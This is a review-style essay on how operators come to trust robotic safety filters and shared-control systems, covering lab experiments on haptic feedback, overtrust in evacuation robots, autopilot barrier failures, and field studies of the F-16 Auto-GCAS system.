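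For example, suppose an operator steers left while the robot wants to go forward at the same speed. The arm moves 18 degrees away from the operator's command if the robot's command has a weight of 0.25, 45 degrees away at 0.5, and 72 degrees away at 0.75. If the operator and the robot want to go the same way, the angle is zero whatever the weight. A robot that predicts its operator well could therefore do a lot of the work while only slightly reducing the operator's sense of agency. Collier and colleagues note that some earlier studies found a stronger sense of agency with more automation.

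This account also fits the racing study, where the smooth filter kept the car close to what the driver had asked for, while the last-resort filter replaced the whole command. But the angle is only a proxy, and a designer should not put minimizing it above everything else. A filter that never contradicted the operator would score perfectly on this measure but would not stop an operator from hitting a blood vessel.

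### Corrections that operators can feel or see

A mismatch may bother operators less if they can tell what the robot is doing and why. *Haptic shared control* conveys this through the controls, by applying a force that nudges the operator's hand toward a safe command but leaves the final decision to the operator. *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions* (2019) tested such forces with 12 people, who flew a simulated drone through a hallway eight times with each of three control methods. Research on this approach repeatedly found that the forces helped people fly, but that people still tended to crash.

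*Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation* (Zhang, Tron and Khurshid, 2021) combined force feedback with a filter that the operator could not overpower. Twelve people flew a simulated drone among 45 tree-like obstacles to photograph four targets. A barrier filter computed the safe command closest to the operator's. Depending on the condition, the drone followed either the operator's command or the filter's, and the control stick either applied a force proportional to the difference between the two or applied no force. Each condition had 48 trials.

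| Drone obeys | Force on the stick | Failed trials out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | No | 26 |
| Operator | Yes | 8 |
| Filter | No | 0 |
| Filter | Yes | 0 |

Force alone prevented most crashes, but one trial in six still failed. The filter alone prevented every crash, so adding force could not improve safety in this task. The force did significantly reduce the disagreement between the operator's command and the safe one. Participants rated their own performance higher with the filter and force together than with no help or with force alone. Average speed did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

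Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that operators understood or accepted the filter better, because the force pushes the hand toward the safe command whether or not the operator knows why the stick is moving. To separate understanding from the effect of the force, researchers could remove the force after some practice and check whether operators still gave safer commands.

Disagreement, which may matter more for over-reliance, was significantly higher when the drone obeyed the filter than when it obeyed the operator. Operators may have steered more carelessly because they noticed that the drone would not crash, which would be a clear example of people relying on a limit to catch their mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement only in successful trials. Without the filter or the force, only 22 of 48 trials counted, presumably the more careful flights, while every flight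 with the filter counted. This alone could make measured disagreement higher with the filter.

More recent experiments also found that people like to know what the robot intends. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) compared no assistance, ordinary assistance, and assistance designed to convey the robot's intention. In the more complex scenes, ordinary assistance did not reduce disagreement, and in one of them it did worse than no assistance. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the assistance that conveyed the robot's intention, one preferred ordinary assistance, and one preferred no assistance.

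*What Is My Robot Thinking?* compared four ways of conveying the robot's inferred goal against two baselines, assistance without feedback and direct teleoperation. Twenty-five people used all six methods to put items on shelves and sort objects.

| Preferred interface | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse sound | 12% | 16% |
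| Rich sound | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visuals | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visuals | 52% | 16% |

In both tasks, 22 of the 25 participants chose a version with feedback. They disagreed on how much feedback was best, and many favored rich visuals for shelving but sparse ones for sorting. Few participants preferred direct teleoperation, unlike in the older studies of assistive robots. The feedback could explain this difference, but so could better assistance, different tasks or different participants.

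Feedback can raise trust without improving performance. In *Exploring Performance and Trust in Teleoperation*, guidance through both vision and touch significantly increased non-expert operators' trust and feeling of control, but it did not make them faster or more accurate, and they found the work more physically demanding. The added trust had some basis because the guidance also helped participants detect failures, and an operator who can notice when the robot is failing has a better reason to trust it the rest of the time.

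A robot can also make its corrections easier to accept by backing off when the operator acts. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) tested this on a legged robot with ten operators. The robot's share of control was 0.3 and dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. Nine of the ten said they would prefer this system for long periods of work, such as eight hours a day, and average trust was higher than with direct control. Operators gave less input than with direct control but did not keep the robot significantly farther from obstacles, so they may have trusted the system more because it made the work easier rather than safer. They were also predicting their preference for a full working day from a short test.

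### Small samples and the choice of measures

The racing study is unusually large for this field. The BarrierIK study had ten participants, which matches the median number in Hagenow and colleagues' survey. That median excludes the 41 papers with fewer than two participants, most of which had no formal user study.

If ten people each try two systems, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only when the average difference between the systems is about as large as the standard deviation of that difference across people. Smaller effects will often be missed, including some that would matter in practice. Suppose a safety filter cut serious mistakes from two in 100 attempts to one in 100. If ten people made ten attempts with each system, they would be expected to make about two serious mistakes without the filter and one with it, which is too small a difference to distinguish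 from chance.

Small samples are more defensible when the participants are experts. Hagenow and colleagues note that many of the smaller studies recruited people such as surgeons, who are hard to find in large numbers but whose reactions are more relevant than those of students. The racing study had 83 participants, which allows better statistics, but the average participant was a novice. An experienced racing driver might object more strongly to a filter that corrects deliberate late braking.

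Some researchers avoid variation between people by testing without live operators. Ibrahim, Elhajj and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Shared Control for Humanized End-Effector Teleoperation*, recorded a person's joystick commands and replayed them three times under direct control and three times under shared control. This is a fair way to compare how smoothly the arm moves, because the inputs are identical. But a study of overrides needs to capture how operators react when the arm does something unexpected. They might push back, slow down or stop trusting the arm, and replayed commands can't show this.

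Besides workload, the studies in the survey often measured tracking error, effort, success rate or completion time. None of these measures trust, and a workload score can hide a problem with it. Suppose an operator's reported mental demand falls by half after a month with a safety filter. The filter may be handling hazards the operator no longer has to worry about, or the operator may have stopped watching. A researcher would also have to test whether the operator still notices hazards that the filter misses to tell which explanation is right.

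Many papers in the survey also used measures invented for their own task, and the field has few shared benchmarks, so small studies are hard to combine into a larger body of evidence. A five-point rating of control in a racing car doesn't measure quite the same thing as a rating of control over a virtual arm, and each study compares its own filter with its own alternatives.

Short experiments also miss the effects of long use. Hagenow and colleagues expect some problems to disappear as people get used to a system and new ones to emerge, for instance if users start choosing tasks because the robot is good at them. Similarly, an operator might gradually accept riskier work because a safety filter has always worked so far, and ten minutes of racing would be too short to show that change.

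### Why acceptance is not calibration

The racing study is good evidence that how a filter intervenes affects how much people like it. The drone experiment and the work on conveying intention suggest the same, though with fewer people. These comparisons mostly don't test whether people rely on a filter as much as its dependability warrants, because each filter was about equally dependable throughout.

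The racing study came closest to varying reliability when it compared having a filter with having none. To test calibration properly, the team would also have needed to run each filter in conditions where it worked less well, such as a wet track not covered in its training.

Suppose a smooth filter and an abrupt one both became unreliable on a wet track, to the same degree. Suppose also that drivers rated their trust in the smooth filter at 4.2 on a dry track and 4.0 on a wet one, and their trust in the abrupt filter at 3.6 and 2.6. Drivers would trust the smooth filter more in both conditions, and researchers who tested only on a dry track would conclude that it was the better design. But drivers using the abrupt filter would be much better at recognizing when not to depend on it.

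This pattern is plausible because a driver may not notice when some of a filter's many small corrections are wrong, while a single large mistake by a last-resort filter is hard to miss. The opposite is also plausible, because the smooth filter acted for three minutes in ten and showed each correction on the screen, which gave drivers more chances to learn where it worked and where it didn't.

Ratings alone would not show whether drivers trust the filter too much, because the driver's actions are what matter in an emergency. The racing simulator allows a better measure, because its software has both the driver's own command and the corrected one 30 times a second. Researchers could compare when each driver brakes for the same corner with and without a filter. At 50 meters per second, a driver who starts braking 0.3 seconds later because the filter is on travels 15 meters farther before braking.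 That might be reasonable on a dry track with a reliable filter, but braking just as late on a wet track where the filter often fails is overtrust, however satisfied the driver is with the assistance.

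## Experiments on trusting a robot too much or too little

Some researchers have varied a robot's reliability to see whether people's reliance on it changes to match. The important result is the gap between how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose operators accept 90 percent of a robot's good actions and 70 percent of its bad ones. If a warning lowers these figures to 70 and 50 percent, the operators have become more cautious but no better at telling good actions from bad. They have become better at it if the warning lowers only their acceptance of bad actions, to 40 percent. When half the actions are bad, overall acceptance is 60 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second, so the overall rate barely distinguishes the two effects.

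### A mobile robot that misread its signs

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) and *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) report experiments that varied when a remote robot became unreliable. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) describes the method. The robot drove through a course of boxes. Each box had a label, such as "turn right", that operators could read through the robot's camera, and a QR code that the robot seemed to read. Operators could choose the turns themselves or let the robot choose. The robot actually followed a script, which included wrong turns that looked like misread codes.

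Operators had a reason to choose well. Yanco, one of the researchers, says in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans* that the operators' pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and work on secondary tasks.

The 2012 experiment showed that drops in reliability changed both operators' trust and when they switched modes. In surveys after each run, trust fell most when the drop had come in the middle or at the end. In 2013, the team also had operators press a button during the run whenever their trust rose or fell. The button presses showed that early drops seriously damaged trust, an effect that did not appear in the surveys.

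A survey at the end of a run can miss an early loss of trust because trust has time to recover. If an operator's trust falls from 8 to 3 in the second minute of a ten-minute run and then climbs by a point a minute, it is back at 8 before the survey. The operator has still spent about half the run trusting the robot less than at the start, and may have steered by hand when the robot would have done better.

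Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the robot's performance. An operator may therefore keep relying on a robot that has just started to fail, then avoid it after it has recovered.

More worryingly, the 2012 analysis found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. According to a summary of the team's research grant on Grantome, operators also trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation, which suggests that a designer could raise trust by showing operators less of what was going on.

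### Following a robot through smoke

In the best-known experiment on overtrust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had 26 participants walk behind a guide robot to a meeting room and then staged a fire. Half had just seen the robot navigate badly, but all 26 followed it in the emergency. The experiment concerns obedience to a machine's directions rather than shared autonomy, because nobody steered the robot jointly with its software.

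Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In some runs, the robot led people into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. While the participant read an article behind a closed door, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which was marked with exit signs.

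In the study, a recent failure had no visible effect on whether people followed the robot. However, only 13 people saw that failure. As many as about one in five people in general might refuse to follow, and there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the 13 did. It is also debatable how unreasonable these participants were, since the robot had taken a roundabout route but had reached the meeting room in the end, and in the fire it pointed to a real exit.

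Further runs, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, gave stronger evidence of overtrust. In some, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down, yet people still followed it later. In others, it pointed toward a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed it, although obvious mistakes during the emergency made participants question the robot.

Trust ratings did not predict who would follow the robot. Lewis and colleagues note that even participants who rated it poorly as a guide followed it. The team proposes that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. A person might also follow a robot they distrust because they assume the university wouldn't let it lead them into danger.

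Other experiments by the same researchers gave different results. In an earlier navigation task, Robinette found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. In simulated evacuations, people rated unreliable robots as less trustworthy and were less likely to follow them. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in simulations often follow the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The 2016 result may not carry over to a building full of people, because a person alone with a robot in a smoky hallway has no crowd to follow.

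### A safety filter that failed without warning

A 2024 flight-simulator study is more relevant to safety limits, because its autopilot used control barrier functions. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people without pilot training survey a coastline for enemy ships. Each participant classified ships while the autopilot flew, and could redirect it by setting a new waypoint. Flying within range of an enemy ship's weapons damaged the aircraft.

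Participants using the basic autopilot had to avoid those zones themselves. The other autopilot avoided them automatically, using a barrier for each ship. Damage was negligible with either autopilot when there were few ships. When there were many ships and they moved faster, the barriers greatly reduced damage, but missions took longer.

Sometimes the barriers ruled out every command, for example because several weapon zones overlapped. The software found no solution, so the autopilot kept flying toward the ships without any alert. The aircraft took damage when participants failed to reroute it, and these failures produced five unusually high damage scores. Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret the failures as over-reliance, although some participants may have been too busy classifying ships to notice.

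After each mission, participants answered a question about the situation. After using the basic autopilot, they had to estimate how many red targets had appeared, and after using the one that avoided ships, they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area. With many ships, 70.3 percent passed with the basic autopilot and 44.4 percent with the other. This suggests that the filter made people less aware of the danger, but some of the gap may come from the second question being harder. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the control station about as much with either autopilot.

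In interviews, participants who had experienced a barrier failure said they trusted the autopilot less afterward. Most participants said that in real life they would trust it to fly in open areas but not close to enemy ships. This distinction is sensible, and Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the loss of trust as better calibration. But the evidence for this comes from interviews, and the study did not test whether participants who had seen a failure caught the next one. The barriers were also meant specifically for avoiding enemy ships and rarely failed, so people who stopped trusting the autopilot near ships would usually be giving up help that worked.

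### Showing the robot's confidence

One remedy is to display how confident the robot is, so that operators know when to take over. In the 2013 experiment with the misread signs, 12 operators had no such display, 8 had one with meaningful symbols, and 8 had one without them. According to Yanco, the display did not change trust, but operators who had it divided control between themselves and the robot better. The display also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often.

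Operators with the display were more discriminating in their switching, but they reported no difference in how much they trusted the robot. Their average age was 22.2, compared with 37.4 for those without the display, so age could explain some of the difference in switching. The grant summary also reports that status feedback can improve trust, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of difference in reported trust.

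Yanco recommends showing feedback only when the robot is failing, to save operators work. This is reasonable if the robot can detect its failures, but otherwise operators may take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well. For instance, an undetected 3 mm error in a surgical filter's sensors would not lower the confidence it reports as the tool enters the blood vessel.

A robot can also report its confidence before it starts. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) tested this online, with people guiding a robot through a grid. They could switch freely between steering it and letting it drive, and the researchers used this division of control to measure trust. An advance report aligned trust with the robot's proficiency and improved performance, while ratings of trust rose only slightly. This is again an improvement in discrimination, although a mistake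 in an online grid has minor consequences.

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (2026) involved no robot but offers a useful comparison. It tested decision-support software that outlines the sella (the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland) on surgical video. The researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians, 64 of whom finished, to a basic version or to one that added confidence labels, an explanation of the model, and earlier publications about it.

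| Software's performance | Median trust, basic version | Median trust, enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Best clip | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Worst clip | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust fell by 2 points with the enhanced version and by 1.33 with the basic one. The extra information therefore lowered trust where the software was poor without lowering it where the software was good, as a remedy for overtrust should. But the clinicians' own outlines were not significantly more accurate with the enhanced version on either the best or the worst clip, so better-calibrated trust did not clearly lead to better work. The clinicians got the labels and the explanations together, so the study also can't show which of them helped.

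### Announcing an intervention

The evacuation study concluded that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). The autopilot in the Georgia Tech simulator did neither. Its software could have detected that it had found no safe command and sounded an alarm, but Agbeyibor and colleagues did not test one.

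An alarm can warn only of problems the machine detects. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, distinguishes limitations of automated cars from malfunctions. A car that reaches a road it wasn't designed for can issue a takeover request. A malfunction is sudden and unpredicted, so the driver may get no request. Drivers who receive a request at every limitation could come to expect one at every malfunction, and would then trust the car too much when it malfunctions without one.

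Another approach is to direct the operator's attention before anything goes wrong. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a University of Iowa experiment, Smith and Schnell (2026) measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust during live air-combat maneuvers. The team simulated control by autonomous agents, which participants monitored while carrying out other combat tasks. A system for calibrating attention increased trust and performance on these tasks and reduced workload.

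The higher performance is encouraging, but the rise was in overall trust. Pilots might also notice more of an agent's mistakes if the system made them look at the right moments. But if it mainly reassured them, they would trust both good and bad agents more.

Announcing a safety filter's intervention also helps the operator, who can't judge whether the filter was right to act without knowing that it acted. A warning before the intervention, like the symbols in some fighter cockpits, gives the operator a chance to correct the problem first. None of these experiments compared the same intervention with and without a warning, so they don't show whether a warning improves discrimination.

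### Explaining a failure

Research on trust repair examines what a robot should do after a mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, start from the finding that mistakes can dramatically lower a person's view of a robot's trustworthiness, which they divide into three dimensions. Lewis and colleagues list the usual three as ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability matters most for an operator working near a blood vessel, because an apology might make the robot seem better intentioned but would not make its next movement safer.

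The term "trust repair" implies that the lost trust was worth having. In the delivery-robot study, denial kept trust from falling, but this is a success only if that trust was worth keeping. An explanation such as "glare hid the label" is more useful, because the operator can then trust the robot less in glare and as much as before in other conditions.

Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment that tested explanations at different levels of robot reliability. A simulated robot searched buildings for dangers such as chemicals and told its human partner about its beliefs and abilities, for example that its detector was right 70 percent of the time. The explanations raised trust ratings only among people working with the more reliable robot. This improved calibration by widening the gap in trust between the more and less reliable robots, but performance did not improve.

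Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, studied repeated failures by a robot working with people. The type and order of the failures, and whether the robot was aware of them, affected how people saw it. Repetition matters for calibrating trust because an operator can learn to predict a failure that recurs in the same circumstances, whatever the robot says about it.

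### Training with failures

Operators could also learn about failures before they face a real one. Lewis and colleagues report that faults don't necessarily reduce trust when people know about them in advance, probably because knowing what to expect reduces uncertainty. Unchanged trust could mean that people step in when the expected fault occurs and rely on the machine otherwise, which is good for calibration, or that they have merely got used to the fault, which is bad.

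People can learn fairly specific lessons from faults. In research with simulated process controls, distrust spread from a faulty function to other functions in the same subsystem, but not to independent or similar subsystems. Trainers would want operators to discriminate in this way, because an operator who has seen the camera fail should doubt everything that depends on it and nothing else.

In the evacuation experiment, by contrast, a failure minutes earlier made no difference. This may be because participants saw the robot fail to find a meeting room, which was little evidence of whether it could find the way out in a fire. Training would probably have to include failures that matter in an emergency, such as pointing people toward a blocked room. In the Georgia Tech simulator, people's trust did fall after a relevant failure, but that study also did not test whether their later takeovers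 were better timed.

Seeing frightening failures could also make people less willing to help a robot. In *Interaction needs and opportunities for failing robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019) had people watch a real robot pack groceries and gave them chances to help when it failed. After they saw failures that seemed to damage property or threaten someone, the share who helped fell from about 81 to 60 percent. It is sensible for bystanders to keep away from a dangerous robot, but if operators reacted the same way, training with alarming failures could make them slower to intervene when they were needed. All of these studies involved incidental exposure to failures rather than a training program, so they support realistic practice only indirectly.

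### Voluntary and forced handover

A system can ask the operator before it takes over or act without asking. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a study by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, compared the two approaches with 24 army aviators. On a desktop simulator, the aviators tracked a moving circle, responded to lights, answered radio calls and managed fuel, all at the same time. When a model's estimate of their workload passed a threshold, the system either suggested automating one of these tasks or automated it without asking. When the estimate fell too low, the system either suggested handing tasks back or did so without asking.

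Each aviator spent ten minutes with each method, both with and without a panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. The table gives average results for the four combinations.

| Handover and display | Trust in performance (1 to 7) | Gaze on the fuel task while automated | Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced, no panel | 3.87 | 18% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
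| Voluntary, no panel | 4.14 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Forced, panel | 4.03 | 33% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Voluntary, panel | 4.24 | 14% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handover improves trust calibration. Their combined analysis of the trust measures found a significant effect of handover (p = 0.002), but neither trust rating changed significantly when analyzed individually. Only one of the five measures of behavior changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, with aviators looking less at the automated fuel task when they had chosen to automate it (p = 0.049).

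Looking less at a task is only weak evidence that aviators trusted the automation, and it doesn't show whether their trust matched the automation's reliability. With forced handover, the system could return the fuel task at any moment, so even an aviator who trusted the automation had good reason to keep checking that task. More importantly, the automation performed at a fixed level throughout, about 85 percent for tracking and 80 percent for the other tasks, so the study can't show whether either method helps people tell good automation from bad.

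The effect on understanding is larger, but one of the sample questions used to measure it asked which jobs had been automated in the previous round. People who switched the automation themselves will find that easier to answer. The forced condition also took away all control over the automation, not just the chance to agree to each change. A fairer test of consent would add a third condition in which the system announces a handover and carries it out unless the operator objects.

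The study's advice to hide the panel has even weaker support. On average, aviators predicted events better with the panel, their pupils widened less and their multitasking scores were higher, yet Vogl and colleagues say that the panel increased workload and reduced the ability to predict events. Only some of the results, such as the lower understanding with the panel, support hiding it.

Even if voluntary handover proves better for managing workload, it can't replace a safety limit, because a pilot who has lost consciousness can't consent to a recovery. Vogl and colleagues accept this and reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to regain control.

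### What affects trust most

One meta-analysis, which pooled results from many studies, sorted the main influences on trust in robots into those of the person, the robot and the environment. Lewis and colleagues describe a 40-item trust questionnaire whose developers drew on this analysis. From their own review of experiments, they conclude that reliability has a large effect on trust, reliance and performance, while information about how the robot works has a relatively minor effect, mainly on trust.

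The experiments on remedies are consistent with this ranking. A confidence display or an explanation usually changed trust only slightly, while failures could change it sharply. But a factor with a small average effect can still improve calibration. If confidence labels raise trust by one point when a machine is good and lower it by one point when it is bad, a pooled estimate would show no effect. Pooled estimates would be more useful for safety if they compared how strongly trust follows reliability with and without each remedy.

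### Simulated danger and student participants

Most of these experiments put nobody in danger, which can change the results. Lewis and colleagues report that people are more reluctant to use automation when bad outcomes are more likely, and that after losing trust in it, they take longer to use it again when the risk is high. If so, safe experiments should overstate how readily people rely on a failing machine. But in the evacuation studies, people followed an unreliable robot more readily through artificial smoke than in a computer simulation.

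The two findings are compatible if danger also leaves people less time to think. A supervisor who has time to choose between a robot and manual control may become more careful as the stakes rise, while someone in a smoky hallway follows the first guidance offered. High-risk robot work includes both situations, since a surgeon planning the next cut is more like the supervisor and a pilot seconds from the ground is more like the person in the hallway.

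Realistic evacuation experiments are hard to run in person, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) proposes virtual reality as a substitute. Researchers can test more variations of a fire in virtual reality, but participants know they can take off the headset. Because the simulated and physical evacuations had such different results, researchers would first have to show that people behave in virtual smoke as they did in the real hallway.

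The choice of participants also limits what these experiments show about professionals. Most volunteers in the evacuation study were college students, and those in the Georgia Tech simulator had an average age of 23. A trained crew would know the exits, or the signs of a failing autopilot, and would have procedures for both. The experiments can therefore show that a silent failure is easy to miss, but the share of volunteers who missed it is a poor estimate of the share of professionals who would.

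However, expertise does not guarantee well-calibrated trust. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which skilled specialists trusted diagnostic software too much, and many reports in which pilots blamed their failure to monitor on excessive trust in autopilots and similar systems. Recruiting experts does not make an experiment realistic either. The aviators in the army study had an average of about 2,590 flight hours, but they lost only points for a mistake with the simulated fuel tanks.

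## Field studies of fighter pilots with automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on F-16s since 2014. It is a last-resort filter that pilots can switch off. These pilots risk their lives, unlike participants in experiments where only points are at stake. Researchers questioned pilots about the system both before and after it entered service, providing evidence about trust in an override during everyday work. Robotics mostly lacks such evidence.

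The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### From prediction to pull-up

The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts its path and compares that path with a profile of the ground nearby (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). If a collision is imminent, it levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft is clear.

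Before the system acts, two chevrons (arrowheads pointing at each other) appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move toward the middle and meet when the automatic recovery begins. A pilot who sees them moving together can pull up before the system does.

The Air Force already had systems that only warned the pilot, but a 2005–06 study for the Defense Department found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite the addition of many such systems. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond with the wrong maneuver. Pilots also turned warning systems off because of false alarms.

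### Measuring when a recovery comes too early

The designers gave the new system three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions with the ground. Avoiding harm comes first because software with control of an aircraft can crash it, as happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

To satisfy the second rule, the designers had to find out when pilots consider a recovery too early. Earlier projects had tried to define this by height above the ground, but this team used time. In flight tests, pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They rated their anxiety afterward, which helped the team tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

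The tests yielded a nuisance budget of 1.5 seconds. This is the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as too early and the last moment when an aggressive pull-up would still clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues report that the figure should hold for other aircraft, because differences in how well they maneuver affect only the pull-up.

For example, an F-16 in a 30-degree dive at 600 miles per hour loses about 134 meters of height a second. A 5-g pull-up from that dive uses about 240 meters, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up to 5 g. Adding 1.5 seconds of descent gives a window for starting the recovery that runs from about 440 meters above the ground down to 240. Starting higher than this annoys the pilot, and below 240 meters the aircraft can't pull up in time.

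No warning fits into this window, because even pilots who know what is happening need at least 2 seconds to reliably begin a proper recovery. In this dive, the warning would have to come at about 510 meters. By the pilots' own standard, any warning early enough to be useful is a nuisance. The designers therefore automated the recovery so that it would not depend on the pilot's reaction time.

The budget also has to cover the system's errors. If the terrain map could be wrong by 67 meters, the system would have to start the recovery half a second earlier in this dive, which is a third of the budget. With poor data, designers would have to choose between interrupting pilots too soon and sometimes starting the recovery too late.

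### Test pilots before the system entered service

Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and a recovery similar to the one they had learned to fly.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues give more detail on the same 15 pilots in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. The pilots had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years. Eleven of them marked their first and current levels of trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was. They tended to trust it too little at first and later move close to the line where trust equals capability, but slightly below it.

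The pilots supplied both numbers, so the apparent calibration in the graph shows only that their trust came to match their own opinion of the system, which could be wrong. They also marked their initial trust from memory, after years of good experience.

The pilots were surprisingly willing to give up control. About 65 percent said the highest level of automation they would accept was level 7 on a ten-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. But some thought the system would help their colleagues and that they would not need it themselves. This confidence could lead a pilot to switch the system off, even though skilled pilots can also pass out.

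These pilots had helped test the system, and most strongly agreed that they trusted its engineers and managers. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. Pilots who first encountered the system when it was installed on their aircraft could have reacted differently.

### Pilots after the system entered service

The wider pilot community had put up "fierce resistance" to the system, according to *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017). NASA's Mark Skoog says in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that opinion reversed completely within weeks of the system's introduction. Skoog worked on the system for years, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right about the timing, few pilots could have experienced a recovery before changing their minds, and they may have come to accept the system because it did not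 interfere with their flying.

An online survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots measured their attitudes to the system and psychological factors that might explain their trust. Trust was related to characteristics of the pilot, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. Only about 12 percent of the pilots (17 people) reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying, so the others had to base their trust on training, stories and uneventful flights.

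With so few activations, the survey was unlikely to show how one changes trust. A standard test comparing 17 pilots with the other 125 would need a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Because the survey measured attitudes, it also couldn't show whether pilots relied on the system too much in the air.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, and whether it affected their flying. The interviews were the first year of a study planned to last four years, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The team concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Pilots reported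 that activations did not damage their reputations, which removes one possible reason for switching the system off.

"Appropriately" is the researchers' judgment, based on what pilots told them. Their reasons include the pilots' healthy skepticism, the lives the system had saved, and the pilots' tendency to blame its faults on hardware. Blaming hardware may be correct, and it may be a sensible way to keep trusting the software. But this reason is less reassuring than the others because a recovery depends on both, and a pilot with a faulty sensor is no better protected than one with faulty software.

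*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used the data from the 142 pilots to test a standard model of why people adopt technology. Pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to report using it. Ease of use was only moderately related to how useful they thought it was, which makes sense for a system that runs in the background. The analysis can't establish which came first, since pilots who leave the system on may come to regard it as useful. It measured acceptance rather than how well pilots' trust was calibrated, which would require records of when and in what conditions they switched the system off.

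### Lives saved and crashes not prevented

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the latest count, crediting the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same totals in *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory's 2021 count, in *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

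Some of these differences arise because the sources date from different times, but people also disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, a stealth fighter. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. In one of the incidents, in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico when an alert sounded, and the pilot recovered without the system taking over. That incident may be evidence about warnings, but it isn't evidence that an override works.

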